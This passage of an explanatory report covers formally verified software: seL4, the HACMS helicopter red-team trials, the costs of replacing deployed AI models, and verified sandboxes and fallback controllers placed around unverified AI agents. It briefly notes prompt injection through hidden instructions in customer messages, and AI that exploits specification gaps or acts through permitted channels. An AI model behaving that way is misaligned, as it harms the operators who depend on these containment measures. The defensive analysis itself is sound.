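Bhargavan's claim therefore holds in a narrow sense, because these three faults didn't make the program give wrong answers. But Cryspen's status page listed both modules as verified for correctness, which misled anyone who relied on it. Mozilla's practice of running the HACL* proofs with every change would have exposed the problem.

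Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, later counted thirteen flaws, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs. One of the nine caused decryption failures in Signal. Kobeissi, who runs Symbolic Software, found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified library, but the two projects differed greatly in how they documented what they had proved and in whether their builds ran the proofs.

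The two sides also argued about conduct. Cryspen closed Kobeissi's proposed fixes, then released fixes for several of the flaws and credited Kobeissi with reporting two, according to an advisory republished by GCVE (2026). A critic quoted in Briefly's *Cryptographer fights RustSec ban over bug reports* thought Kobeissi's attacks on Cryspen were disproportionate. Bhargavan conceded that "we did not do great with these advisories", quoted in flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*.

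### Which barriers AI lowers

Product engineers distrust generated code because they fear they won't be able to maintain it. Ho and colleagues avoid this problem by verifying Rust code that engineers write themselves for SymCrypt, the main encryption library in Windows. A tool translates the Rust into Lean, AI agents write the proofs, and Lean's kernel checks them. People still review the specifications and the final theorems.

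The project covers 16,680 lines of Rust, about half of it experimental code that Microsoft doesn't distribute. Ho and colleagues estimate the cost at a few dollars a line, or about $50,000 in total at $3 a line. For comparison, seL4 took half a working day per line. The verified code's speed is mostly good. Its SHA-3 hashing code is 8% faster than Microsoft's C version, although the experimental SHA-2 code is about 40% slower.

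The proofs also caught a dangerous mistake in code for FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. One function was supposed to return 255 when two lists of numbers matched and 0 when they didn't. It combined all the differences into one 16-bit number, subtracted 1 and discarded the lowest 8 bits instead of all 16. If the differences combined to 65,535, the function returned 255, wrongly reporting a match.

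AI can also verify libraries that are already in use, so their owners don't have to replace them. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified one library without changing its executable code. Once the system had the library's main specifications and a set of trusted definitions, the work took 11.4 hours and cost $467. Where owners do need a replacement, AI should make it much cheaper to copy an old interface, match a company's code style or support another processor, and to repair the proofs afterwards.

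Proofs in different systems are still hard to combine. Everest could switch safely between C and assembly versions of a routine because it had proved both in the same framework. Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential* says that researchers have written dozens of incompatible mathematical definitions of C, and calls for AI to help build shared ones. Until shared definitions exist, a company that buys proved parts from several suppliers will have to trust the unproved connections between them, which is where most of libcrux's bugs were.

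Certification can also take far longer than the proof. Encryption software for the US government needs approval under the FIPS standard, which can take more than a year. Microsoft chose a way of shipping its Rust code that preserves SymCrypt's certification, but a smaller supplier with a new library would have to start the approval process from the beginning. Liability is another obstacle. Open-source licences normally disclaim responsibility for faults, so a manufacturer that installs a free proved library in an infusion pump may still have to answer for any failure, and can feel safer keeping the old part even when it is no safer.

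A proof that code implements a cipher correctly is also of little use if somebody breaks the cipher. According to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), US agencies announced in early December 2026 that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some of the encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat. If a cipher is broken, owners may need to change the algorithm itself, and a well-designed interface makes that easier. With EverCrypt, Everest's combined encryption library, a program can switch to a different hashing algorithm by changing one line.

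## What a few verified components can protect

A product can contain a verified encryption library and still run far more unproved code than proved code. How much safer the proof makes it depends on the routes open to an attacker. Proving a component that lies on every route, such as the kernel that isolates programs from one another, limits what any breach can reach, however many bugs remain elsewhere. The weakest-link argument, that attackers take the easiest route and so proving some parts only moves the attack to others, applies to components that attackers can avoid.

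### The arithmetic of doors and walls

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory's network has ten entry points, such as a web page and a port for maintenance laptops, and that attackers have a 0.1 chance of breaching each one in a given year. The chance that all ten hold is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so the chance of a breach is 65%. If engineers verify one entry point so that it can't be breached, the chance of a breach falls to 1 − 0.9⁹, or 61%. Verifying five lowers it to 41%, and verifying nine lowers it to 10%. Each entry point verified reduces the chance of a breach by more than the one before, from four percentage points for the first to ten for the last.

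Suppose an attacker who gets in must also cross an isolation layer to reach the machinery, and the layer fails half the time. The risk of damage is 0.65 × 0.5, or about 33%. If a proof cuts the layer's failure rate to 1%, the risk falls to 0.65%. To get the same result without improving the layer, engineers would have to cut the chance of breaching each entry point from 10% to about 0.13%.

These figures assume that failures are independent, but entry points often share code. If all ten use the same library and a flaw in it is the only way in, they fail together, and the chance of a breach is 10%. Proving the library correct removes that risk, but perfecting a single entry point doesn't reduce it, so the library is itself a chokepoint. The layer's failures may also depend on the breaches, since attackers skilled enough to get in are probably better than average at crossing the layer. If 10%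 of them could cross it, the risk would be 6.5% with independent entry points.

The figures also assume that attackers cannot bypass the layer. If there is a 5% chance that an attacker does so, perhaps with a stolen password, the total risk is 5.6% with the verified layer, compared with 36% with the old one. Most of the remaining risk comes from the bypass, so even a perfect layer would lower the total only to 5%.

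Isolation doesn't protect what is inside a breached compartment. An attacker who breaches a web server can steal the customer records on it without reaching the machinery in another compartment.

### Who builds the wall

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared ways that people's separate efforts combine to produce a shared benefit. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied the comparison to computer systems and illustrated it with a city's defences. If the city has one wall of varying height, its safety depends on the lowest point, which is the weakest-link case. If it has several walls, its safety depends on the highest one, which is the best-shot case.

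Varian assumes that each person weighs their effort against what they would lose if the defences failed. In the weakest-link case, the person with the least to gain for their effort determines how safe everyone is. In the best-shot case, the person with the most to gain for their effort does all the work, and everyone else relies on it.

Suppose two companies supply software for a helicopter. A crash would cost the flight-software company 100 and the camera company 5. Each unit of effort costs 1, and x units reduce the chance of failure to e^(−x). A company acting alone would stop when another unit of effort saved less than it cost, leaving a failure chance of 1% for the flight company and 20% for the camera company. If the helicopter is only as safe as its less reliable program, the flight company gains nothing by making more effort than the camera company, and the chance of a crash is 20%.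 If the flight company can isolate its software from camera faults, the chance of a crash falls to 1%, whatever the camera company does.

An isolation layer can turn a weakest-link problem into something close to a best-shot problem, so a careful company no longer depends on its least careful supplier. But the company that builds the layer pays for all of it, while everyone it protects shares the benefit. This may be one reason seL4, a microkernel whose first proof took about 20 person-years, has relied heavily on public money.

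Varian also models an attacker. If the defender's costs are lower than the attacker's, relative to what each has at stake, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to deter further attacks. AI is lowering costs for both sides. A defender is unlikely to have the advantage at every entry point, but might have it at one small kernel.

### Attacking a helicopter in flight

The best test of the chokepoint argument is HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a DARPA programme of three 18-month phases that ended in 2017. It used a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. The red team, whose job was to break into both aircraft, came from the research firm Draper and the security company AIS, according to Aviation Today (2016).

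The rules gave the red team the source code and all the design documents but no physical access to the vehicles, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). The red team even took part in design meetings (Fisher, *DARPA’s HACMS Program*).

In six weeks of testing, the red team connected to the original quadcopter in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took control of the quadcopter. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team compromised the original helicopter's software within an hour, through configuration and memory faults in other suppliers' components.

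In the first phase, researchers replaced about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language that produces memory-safe C, and proved that the quadcopter would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message. The red team spent another six weeks on it and found no way to break in. This is good evidence for rewriting most of a system's software, but it doesn't show how much a few verified components can protect.

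In the second phase, researchers gave the quadcopter a second computer for communications and flight plans. It ran seL4 with two partitions. One held the security-critical code, and the other held an ordinary Linux system with unverified camera software, because real products always contain some code that nobody can replace. Boeing's engineers arranged the helicopter's software similarly. DARPA then gave the red team root access (full administrator control) to the Linux partition, as if the team had already broken in. In terms of the factory example, DARPA set the chance of a breach to 100% and tested only the layer.

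After six weeks, the red team had neither escaped from the partition nor disrupted either vehicle's flight. In one test, the team attacked from inside the quadcopter during flight. The attack destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

In February 2017 the helicopter flew a mission near Mesa, Arizona, while under cyberattack. A safety pilot was aboard but never touched the controls. Malware from a USB device tried to spread from the data-logging software to the rest of the mission computer, and malicious camera software tried to change the route so that the helicopter would enter simulated forbidden airspace. Neither attack affected its safe operation. By then the helicopter also had a verified geofence, a monitor that overrides other software if the aircraft is about to leave its permitted area.

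DARPA brought the quadcopter to the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2021, and nobody there compromised it either. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, attackers who targeted a version without the isolation got in through its camera, overwrote the encryption keys that protected its commands, and flew it back to their own base.

A failed attack doesn't prove that no attack exists, and today's AI models can search more persistently than a few people could in six weeks. But the same red team had easily broken into both original vehicles, which makes the comparison fairly convincing. The team's final report described the modified vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack" and found no isolation failures in the verified components.

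### Retrofitting the helicopter

The mission computer's original software was 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, describes how Boeing's engineers changed it.

The engineers first ran all the software unmodified in a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. This added no security, because an attacker who got into the software still controlled all of it, but it allowed the engineers to then split the software into several virtual machines with narrow channels between them. Next, they rewrote the communications, encryption and mission-management code as small components that run directly on seL4, and left the camera and its Linux system in a virtual machine. Finally, they worked out what an attacker could do from each part.

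The network component was still ordinary C. An attacker who took it over could change or inject messages, but the encryption component would reject them, and every message from the ground had to pass through the encryption component to reach the flight computer. The flight computer kept VxWorks, an unverified commercial operating system. Cofer and colleagues accepted this because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world.

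seL4 enforces such a design with capabilities. A capability is a token, held by the kernel, that gives a program specific rights over one object, such as a page of memory or a communication channel. If the camera's virtual machine has no capability for the channel to the flight computer, no bug in the camera software can make seL4 deliver a message there. The proofs establish that a program can't change data without permission and that it can't acquire more authority than the initial configuration allows.

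That configuration is also a source of risk. A system like the helicopter's has tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one mistaken permission could create a vulnerability. seL4's developers therefore built a tool that generates the configuration from a diagram of the components, along with a proof that the configuration matches the diagram. The final argument that these proofs make the entire aircraft secure remained informal.

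### seL4 since HACMS

DARPA has since applied the HACMS tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In *seL4: Operating Systems With the Reliability of Mathematics* (2026), Gernot Heiser, one of the kernel's creators, writes that seL4's first mass-market use came in 2024, when the Chinese carmaker NIO launched its ONVO L60 electric car with the kernel inside. He also lists an aircraft-to-ground voice system and national security systems among its uses.

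Talks described in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) show some interest in seL4 from owners of old equipment. The engineering company ABB has evaluated it for protection and control systems in energy and transport, which contain software written over decades. ABB wants to update the less critical programs without disturbing the certified safety functions, which could avoid much of the cost of recertification. DornerWorks, an American engineering firm, is building a virtual machine for old satellite software, so that owners can move applications onto a secure system one at a time while keeping the satellite working throughout.

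seL4 is still rare compared with unverified microkernels. One speaker put the number of cars with BlackBerry's QNX at over 275 million. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes" because it has no file system, networking or device drivers, and most successful projects have needed its creators or their former students. Newer systems built on top of it should help. In one of them, LionsOS, a second-year student wrote an Ethernet driver of 569 lines, where the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775.

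In 2026 the verification company Proofcraft completed the security proofs of the seL4 kernel for AArch64, the ARM design in most phones. Researchers had already proved that seL4 follows its specification on these processors and prevents unauthorised changes to data. The new proof covers confidentiality, meaning that a program can't learn another program's information without permission. It was difficult partly because AArch64 processors can keep one program's numbers in their floating-point registers after switching to another program, so the kernel has to stop the second program from reading them.

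The proof covers seL4's C code. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs down to the compiled machine code only for an older ARM design and 64-bit RISC-V, so AArch64 users apparently still have to trust the compiler. The multi-core version of seL4 is also unverified.

### Ways past a proved kernel

A product can use seL4 without using the verified version. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a bug that let a program crash the kernel on Intel-type processors with virtual machines enabled, an unverified configuration. The bug had been in every release since version 4. A later release, announced in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, fixed further problems in unverified configurations and in code outside the proofs, some of which Anthropic had reported. The announcement mentions no flaw in anything the proofs cover, which is a good sign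 for the proofs, but the reports also show that attackers would look for flaws in the unverified parts.

Stolen passwords are a bigger problem. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised user may give the aircraft any order, including one that destroys it, and they saw no straightforward defence against an attacker who took over that user's identity. Even a perfectly isolated aircraft would obey the attacker. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) objects that HACMS also did not address commands that look harmless but make the aircraft fail. Checking that a message is authentic and well formed doesn't stop such commands.

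Hardware can undermine the proofs too. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads the same rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows change, which could alter data the program has no permission to access. Verification can't rule this out unless the model of the hardware includes it.

Programs can also leak information through side channels, such as how long an operation takes. If two programs share a processor's cache (a small, fast memory), one may be able to infer what the other has been reading by timing its own reads. seL4's confidentiality proof doesn't cover timing leaks. Researchers are working on a way to block them, but haven't finished verifying it.

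Attackers can also avoid the protected machine. If a hospital runs its infusion pumps on seL4 but keeps the dosage instructions on an old, unprotected server, an attacker can change the instructions, and the pumps will carry them out correctly. This is the strongest version of the weakest-link argument, because a hospital has many old systems and isolation on one machine doesn't protect the others. It's a reason to choose chokepoints by looking at the whole hospital rather than one device at a time.

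The kernel's proof is still useful despite these objections. HACMS closed a route that had let attackers take over a helicopter in an hour. Stealing an operator's credentials or attacking through cache timing is also usually harder to repeat across thousands of machines than exploiting a software bug they share. But each further proof adds less protection once most of the risk comes from attacks that bypass the verified software.

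### Which chokepoints to prove first

Fisher and colleagues list nine kinds of software worth verifying, including kernels, compilers, web browsers and file systems. Galois would also verify access control. For old infrastructure, the order below seems sensible. It prioritises parts that many attacks must get through, are hard to bypass, and are small enough to specify.

| Rank | Component | What it can stop | Main ways past it |
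|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Isolation kernels and hypervisors (which run virtual machines) | A breach spreading from one program to others on the same machine | Hardware faults, timing, permitted messages |
| 2 | Safety monitors, such as a geofence | Commands that would take a machine outside safe limits, whatever caused them | False sensor readings, harm within the limits |
| 3 | Code that authenticates commands and software updates | Forged orders and malicious updates | Stolen passwords and keys |
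| 4 | Parsers at a network's gateway | Malformed messages from outside | Harmful messages in the correct format |
| 5 | Compilers | Faults added to every program they compile | Faults already in the source code |

Isolation comes first because the other components depend on it. Malware that can overwrite a geofence's memory can switch the geofence off, even if engineers have proved its code correct.

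Safety monitors rank above authentication because they can still work after someone steals a password, unless the password also lets the thief disable them. Their specifications can be short, since "never exceed this pressure" is much easier to write down than everything a chemical plant should do. But each kind of machine needs its own limits, and an emergency may require an operator to override them.

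Parsers would rank higher if every message passed through a single one. In most networks, dozens of programs each parse incoming data in their own way, so verifying one parser leaves the others open to attack. A gateway that checks all incoming messages puts one parser in front of all these programs, but only for the formats it understands. Compilers rank last because attackers have so many easier bugs to exploit.

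Many old controllers can't run seL4, because their processors lack the memory-protection hardware it needs. Their owners could still put a separate computer running seL4 between the controller and the network, much as the helicopter's mission computer shielded its flight computer. The controller's software wouldn't have to change, but the new computer wouldn't stop someone who plugged a laptop directly into the controller.

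## Why deployed AI models and agents are hard to replace

AI companies often withdraw a model within two years of releasing it, whereas a factory controller can run the same firmware for twenty years. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and removed it from its own API in October 2025. In the race model, that 16-month life corresponds to a retirement rate of 75% a year, compared with 2–10% for old government, factory and hospital systems.

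By that measure, AI models are hardly entrenched, but an organisation that loses one usually replaces it with another unverified model and keeps most of what it built around the first.

### What has to change besides the model

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to read reports of power cuts, work out which part of the network has failed and send a repair crew. The table lists what the company would have to change to replace the agent. The times are rough estimates for a large organisation, except those for the model and for military approval, which come from people involved in the US military's switch away from Claude in 2026.

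| Layer | What switching involves | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Sending requests to a different model | Minutes |
| Prompts and tests | Rewriting instructions that suited the old model and checking the new one's answers | Days to weeks |
| Stored data and memory | Moving past cases, rebuilding search indexes, retraining any customised model | Weeks |
| Tool connections and permissions | Reconnecting the network map and crew schedule, and deciding what the new agent may do | Weeks to months |
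| Contracts and security approvals | Leaving one contract, negotiating another, passing a security review | Months, or 12–18 months for some military systems |
| Staff skills | Training people to do or check the work themselves | Months to years |
| Redesigned processes | Rebuilding the jobs and departments that the agent replaced | Years |

Changing the model is quick because many suppliers accept requests in the same format. A developer may only have to change an address, a key and a model name. A source close to the defence contractor Palantir calls the change "simple" in Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* Some companies also put a gateway between their software and the models. Sri Lanka Telecom built one because suppliers' updates kept forcing it to rework its products, according to IBM Institute for Business Value's *The calculus of AI sovereignty*.

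Prompts take time to adapt to a new model because developers adjust them until one particular model behaves well. Even an upgrade from the same supplier can stop them working as intended. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave 50 easy programming problems to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around its code, a problem that is easy to fix once somebody notices it.

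If the electricity company's agent handles 10,000 reports a month, and the old and new models disagree on 3% of them, somebody has to judge 300 cases. At five minutes each, this takes only 25 hours. But the most dangerous reports, such as a live cable lying across a road, may come in only twice a month, so a month of testing provides little evidence of how well the new model handles them.

The company owns its past cases and can move them fairly easily. A customised version of a supplier's closed model is usually harder to move, because the supplier keeps the weights (the numbers that training produces). Tool connections have become more portable since Anthropic published a common standard for them, the Model Context Protocol, in 2024. Permissions are harder to transfer. After watching the old agent for a year, the company may have let it send out crews without asking anyone, but giving a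 new agent the same freedom on its first day would be unwise.

Many firms buy their AI models through a cloud provider that also stores their data, so contracts can tie them to that provider as well as to the AI supplier. The European Commission has said that Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud businesses "appear to benefit from lock-in effects and high switching costs", CIO Dive reports.

Staff can lose skills quickly. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, before and after the clinics began using AI to help find growths. The doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of these examinations before AI was introduced and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop.

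Redesigned processes are probably the hardest layer to reverse. If the electricity company has closed the desk that took these reports, it can't go back to people without hiring and training a new team, so in practice it can replace the agent only with another agent. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that nearly three-quarters of the companies that profit most from AI had fundamentally redesigned workflows around it, up from 55% a year earlier. Only a quarter of the other companies had done so.

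### Falling prices and open models

Customers have strong reasons to change models. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate for the research group Epoch AI that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. The decline slows from 75-fold a year just after a model first reaches the score to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

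But a low enough price also removes a reason to switch. Suppose the electricity company pays $100,000 a year for its model, and testing a replacement costs $50,000. If a rival offers an equally capable model for a thirteenth of the price, switching saves about $92,000 a year, which more than covers the testing. After that, the company pays only about $7,700 a year, so even a free model would take more than six years to repay the next round of testing.

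Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what customers pay. One reader commented that finished work also requires retries, checks and a person's approval, and expected their cost to fall much more slowly. This seems right, and these steps also make up much of the cost of switching to another model or agent.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can also make customers less dependent on one supplier. A customer can move a model from host to host, and no supplier can withdraw a copy the customer already has. But Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, found that companies used open models for 13% of their AI work, down from 19% six months earlier.

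Moving an open model between hosts can also cause problems. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found that the same model could differ between hosts in speed, reliability and the length of text it accepted, and that customers were still using older versions after newer ones came out. An owner who runs a private copy can keep it for as long as the hardware lasts, so open models remove one kind of lock-in but could eventually become legacy software.

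### How often organisations change supplier

Companies change models much more often than they change suppliers. Menlo Ventures' mid-2025 survey, reported by BigDATAwire, found that 11% of teams had changed suppliers in the past year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, and 23% had done neither.

Spending on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface, follows a similar pattern. According to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), only 35% of the ten models with the highest spending were still in the top ten after 12 weeks, but 80% of the top ten developers were. Switching is unusually easy on OpenRouter, so companies that don't use it probably switch developers less often. *State of AI* (2026), which also uses OpenRouter's data, still concludes that switching can become difficult "both technically and behaviorally".

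Companies often add a supplier without dropping the old one. According to SaaStr, an Enterprise Technology Research survey of about 500 respondents found that the share of enterprises using Claude rose from 21% to 48% in the year to March 2026, while the share using OpenAI fell only from 62% to 56%. Okta, whose software manages employees' logins, found in June 2026 that most of its business customers used more than one AI platform. Individuals also use several services. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) found that 170 chatbot users, mostly tech-savvy, used an average of 2.8.

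A company that uses several AI suppliers may still be unable to replace one with another. If the electricity company's lawyers use Gemini and its engineers use Claude, for example, neither department has a backup. IBM's researchers surveyed 1,000 executives in 16 countries between February and April 2026, and 73% described their use of several suppliers as intentional, according to IDM's *AI Vendor Lock-In Now a Business Continuity Risk*. But when the researchers ranked the actual causes, departments making separate choices came first and deliberate risk reduction came last.

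In the same survey, 71% of executives said it would be difficult to switch their main AI supplier or model. Of those who had tried in the past two years, 75% found it difficult, blaming data transfer, retesting, compliance rules and technical lock-in.

Executives who haven't switched AI vendors may underestimate the work. In Zapier's *Nearly 3 in 4 enterprises say losing AI vendors would disrupt core*, a survey of 500 American executives, 89% thought they could change vendors within four weeks. Two-thirds had already tried, and 58% of those said the attempt had failed or taken much more effort than expected. At least 27% of all the executives must therefore have had a bad experience and still expected to finish the next switch within four weeks. Perhaps they learned from the first attempt, but it seems more likely that they were too optimistic.

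IBM and Zapier both sell products meant to make switching easier, so they benefit if lock-in sounds serious. Their surveys are better evidence that switching is often troublesome than of its exact frequency.

### When a supplier withdraws a model

Suppliers sometimes decide for their customers when to replace a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, on the day it released GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was colder, and some said they had lost a companion. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days and didn't remove it from ChatGPT for good until February 2026, when it said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. A small minority, though probably hundreds of thousands of people, had helped delay its retirement by six months.

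A business is less likely to get such a delay. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That is plenty of time to change a model name but may not be enough for a security review. If approval takes 12 to 18 months and a model lasts 16 months, an institution could get permission to use a model that its supplier is about to withdraw. The institution then has to arrange for the supplier to keep the old model running, or get approval for a series of models in advance. Advance approval is more practical, but it means approving models that nobody has tested yet.

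### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The best-documented forced replacement of a deployed AI model is at the US Defense Department. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". In early March 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred its products from military work. PBS reported that President Trump told most other federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately but gave the Pentagon six months because the military had already built them into its platforms.

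Until shortly before then, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be running on the military's classified networks. Two weeks after the designation, the Pentagon's AI chief said it would take more than a month just to begin moving the systems used in operations in Iran (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). The head of one contractor estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months (Air Force Times, 2026).

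The same report said Palantir had used Claude Code to build prompts and workflows for Maven, its platform for intelligence analysis and targeting, and would have to rebuild parts of Maven. It also said developers could lose agents they had built to sift data, and some staff went back to searching large datasets with tools such as Excel. Other staff stalled, partly because they expected the two sides to settle. Some defence companies stopped using Claude immediately, while the military kept using it in Maven until a replacement was ready, according to McNamee.

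The courts gave some encouragement to the staff who were stalling. In August a federal judge in California called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But the department had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and a federal appeals court upheld that designation in September (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

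The move went faster than the contractor had feared. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work by 10 September, and had moved Maven months earlier. The department had stopped using Anthropic's products by 5 October, about seven months after the designation. It missed its end-of-August target because Claude was in so many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), which cites the BBC.

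Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said in an interview that replacing Anthropic's AI at the Pentagon had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He has an interest in saying so, and the staff who went back to using Excel might disagree. Still, this is good evidence that a determined institution can replace a single AI supplier within a year, even on classified networks.

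The military's experience with Claude is weaker evidence about agents. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot, which ran on top of existing software and could not fire a weapon. Staff could fall back on the older tools, which were still in place. Kahn's main worry was that people who had learned to catch Claude's mistakes would miss the different mistakes its replacement made.

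### Where agents and AI-written code are in use

Large companies are adopting agents quickly. Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026. Among those at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their company had moved beyond trials and was expanding its use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller companies stayed at 22%. In early 2026, chief executives told IBM that AI was making 25% of their operational decisions and would make 48% by 2030, though such decisions seem hard to count. Stewart's upper estimate in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) is that nearly two billion agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models.

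Figures for essential services are older, and mostly count AI of any kind:

- **Government.** Federal auditors counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 US agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before.
- **Finance.** British regulators found in 2024 that 75% of financial firms used AI, but only 2% of the uses made decisions with full autonomy.
- **Health.** In 2024, 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI connected to their patient records.

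Utilities are harder to assess, but the McKinsey survey has one relevant figure. In energy and materials, 38% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying a software product because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. The share was 39% in healthcare (from only 47 respondents), 36% at financial institutions and 17% in the public sector.

AI-written code adds directly to the stock of unverified software. By late 2025 AI was writing about half of Google's new code, roughly double the share a year earlier, and that has probably risen since. Companies measure this in different ways and have reason to report a high number. An independent study used a classifier to detect AI-written code on GitHub and estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions American programmers contributed at the end of 2024.

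AI-written code runs without the model that produced it. A billing program that Claude wrote will keep running after its owner switches AI suppliers or stops using AI, so it can last as long as any other program. But the owner may need AI to maintain it if no employee has ever understood it.

### Dependence on AI from any supplier

Lock-in to Anthropic or OpenAI is mainly a commercial problem, because the supplier can raise prices or change its terms. Changing supplier doesn't solve the separate problem of depending on AI that nobody has verified. The Pentagon now has several suppliers, which its technology chief, Emil Michael, considers safer than relying on one, but its staff still depend on summaries from models whose behaviour nobody can guarantee.

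A second model helps if the two make different mistakes. Suppose each misreads 2% of the electricity company's reports. If their errors are independent, both misread the same report only 0.04% of the time, so comparing their answers would catch nearly every mistake. But if they always fail on the same reports, both are wrong 2% of the time and the comparison catches nothing. The real rate is probably in between, since developers train their models on much of the same text. An attacker can also try to make both models fail at once by hiding instructions in a customer's message, which has worked on models from every major developer.

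Few companies could manage for long without AI. Only 6% of the executives in Zapier's survey said they could lose their main AI supplier tomorrow without any interruption, and 27% relied on AI suppliers for most or all of their operations. In IBM's survey, 81% of executives said a seven-day outage at their main supplier would have a severe or critical impact. A standby model from another supplier would help with an outage but not with a fault both models share.

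For that, the electricity company needs people who can still do the job. It could have staff assign repair crews by hand one day a month, which would keep their skills fresh and show whether the old procedure still works. That would cost money, and managers looking for savings would be tempted to stop after a few years without a failure by the agent.

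## Adding guarantees to AI systems already in use

An electricity company that depends on an AI agent can't replace it with one that has been proved safe, because nobody knows how to write such a proof. The company can still put formally verified software around the agent. If the proofs for that software don't rely on assumptions about the agent's model, they remain valid when the company changes models.

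### Why nobody can prove a chatbot honest

A neural network is a long calculation, and researchers can prove facts about calculations. Suppose an artificial neuron outputs 2x − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. If x lies between 0 and 1, then 2x − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so the output always lies between 0 and 1. In 2017 researchers applied a much more elaborate version of this reasoning to networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with 300 neurons. Each neuron is either at zero or active, so these networks have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, while large language models have millions of neurons.

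Even with a faster prover, someone still has to state the theorem. For aircraft, engineers could write it in terms of distances and speeds. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) discusses the rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next, so the specification would need a detailed model of the world. A weaker rule, that the chatbot never gives advice it "believes" to be harmful, requires a reliable way of extracting beliefs from a network. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A rule against lying raises similar problems.

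Developers can measure error rates instead. If a model makes no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, they can be 95% confident that it errs less than 0.1% of the time. For an agent that handles 10,000 reports a month, a 0.1% error rate would still mean about ten monthly errors. The estimate also fails if real reports differ from the test cases, as reports written by an attacker would.

Proofs can do more for the parts around the network:

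| Part | What a proof can establish | What the AI could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Programs inside can't reach files or networks outside | Do harm through permitted channels |
| Permissions | Every action follows a written policy | Take permitted actions for bad reasons |
| Code the AI writes | The program meets its specification | Exploit gaps in the specification |
| Fallback controller | A machine stays within set limits | Perform badly within them |
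| Software that runs the network | The computer calculates the network's output correctly | Give false answers |

Keystone, a project described in *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026), is working on the last of these. Its specification is unusually clean because a language model's next token (a word or part of one) is a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding text. The project also aims to isolate customers from one another when their queries run on the same chip. Software proved to compute the network's answer correctly will still output a lie if that is the network's answer.

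### A simple controller behind a clever one

Control engineers have long had to use components they can't verify. In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which combines an unverified advanced controller with a simple verified one and a rule for switching between them.

Suppose an AI controls the flow of water into a tank, and the water must never rise above 10 metres. The verified controller can only close the inlet valve. At full flow the water rises 0.5 metres a minute, the valve takes two minutes to close, and a monitor checks the level every minute.

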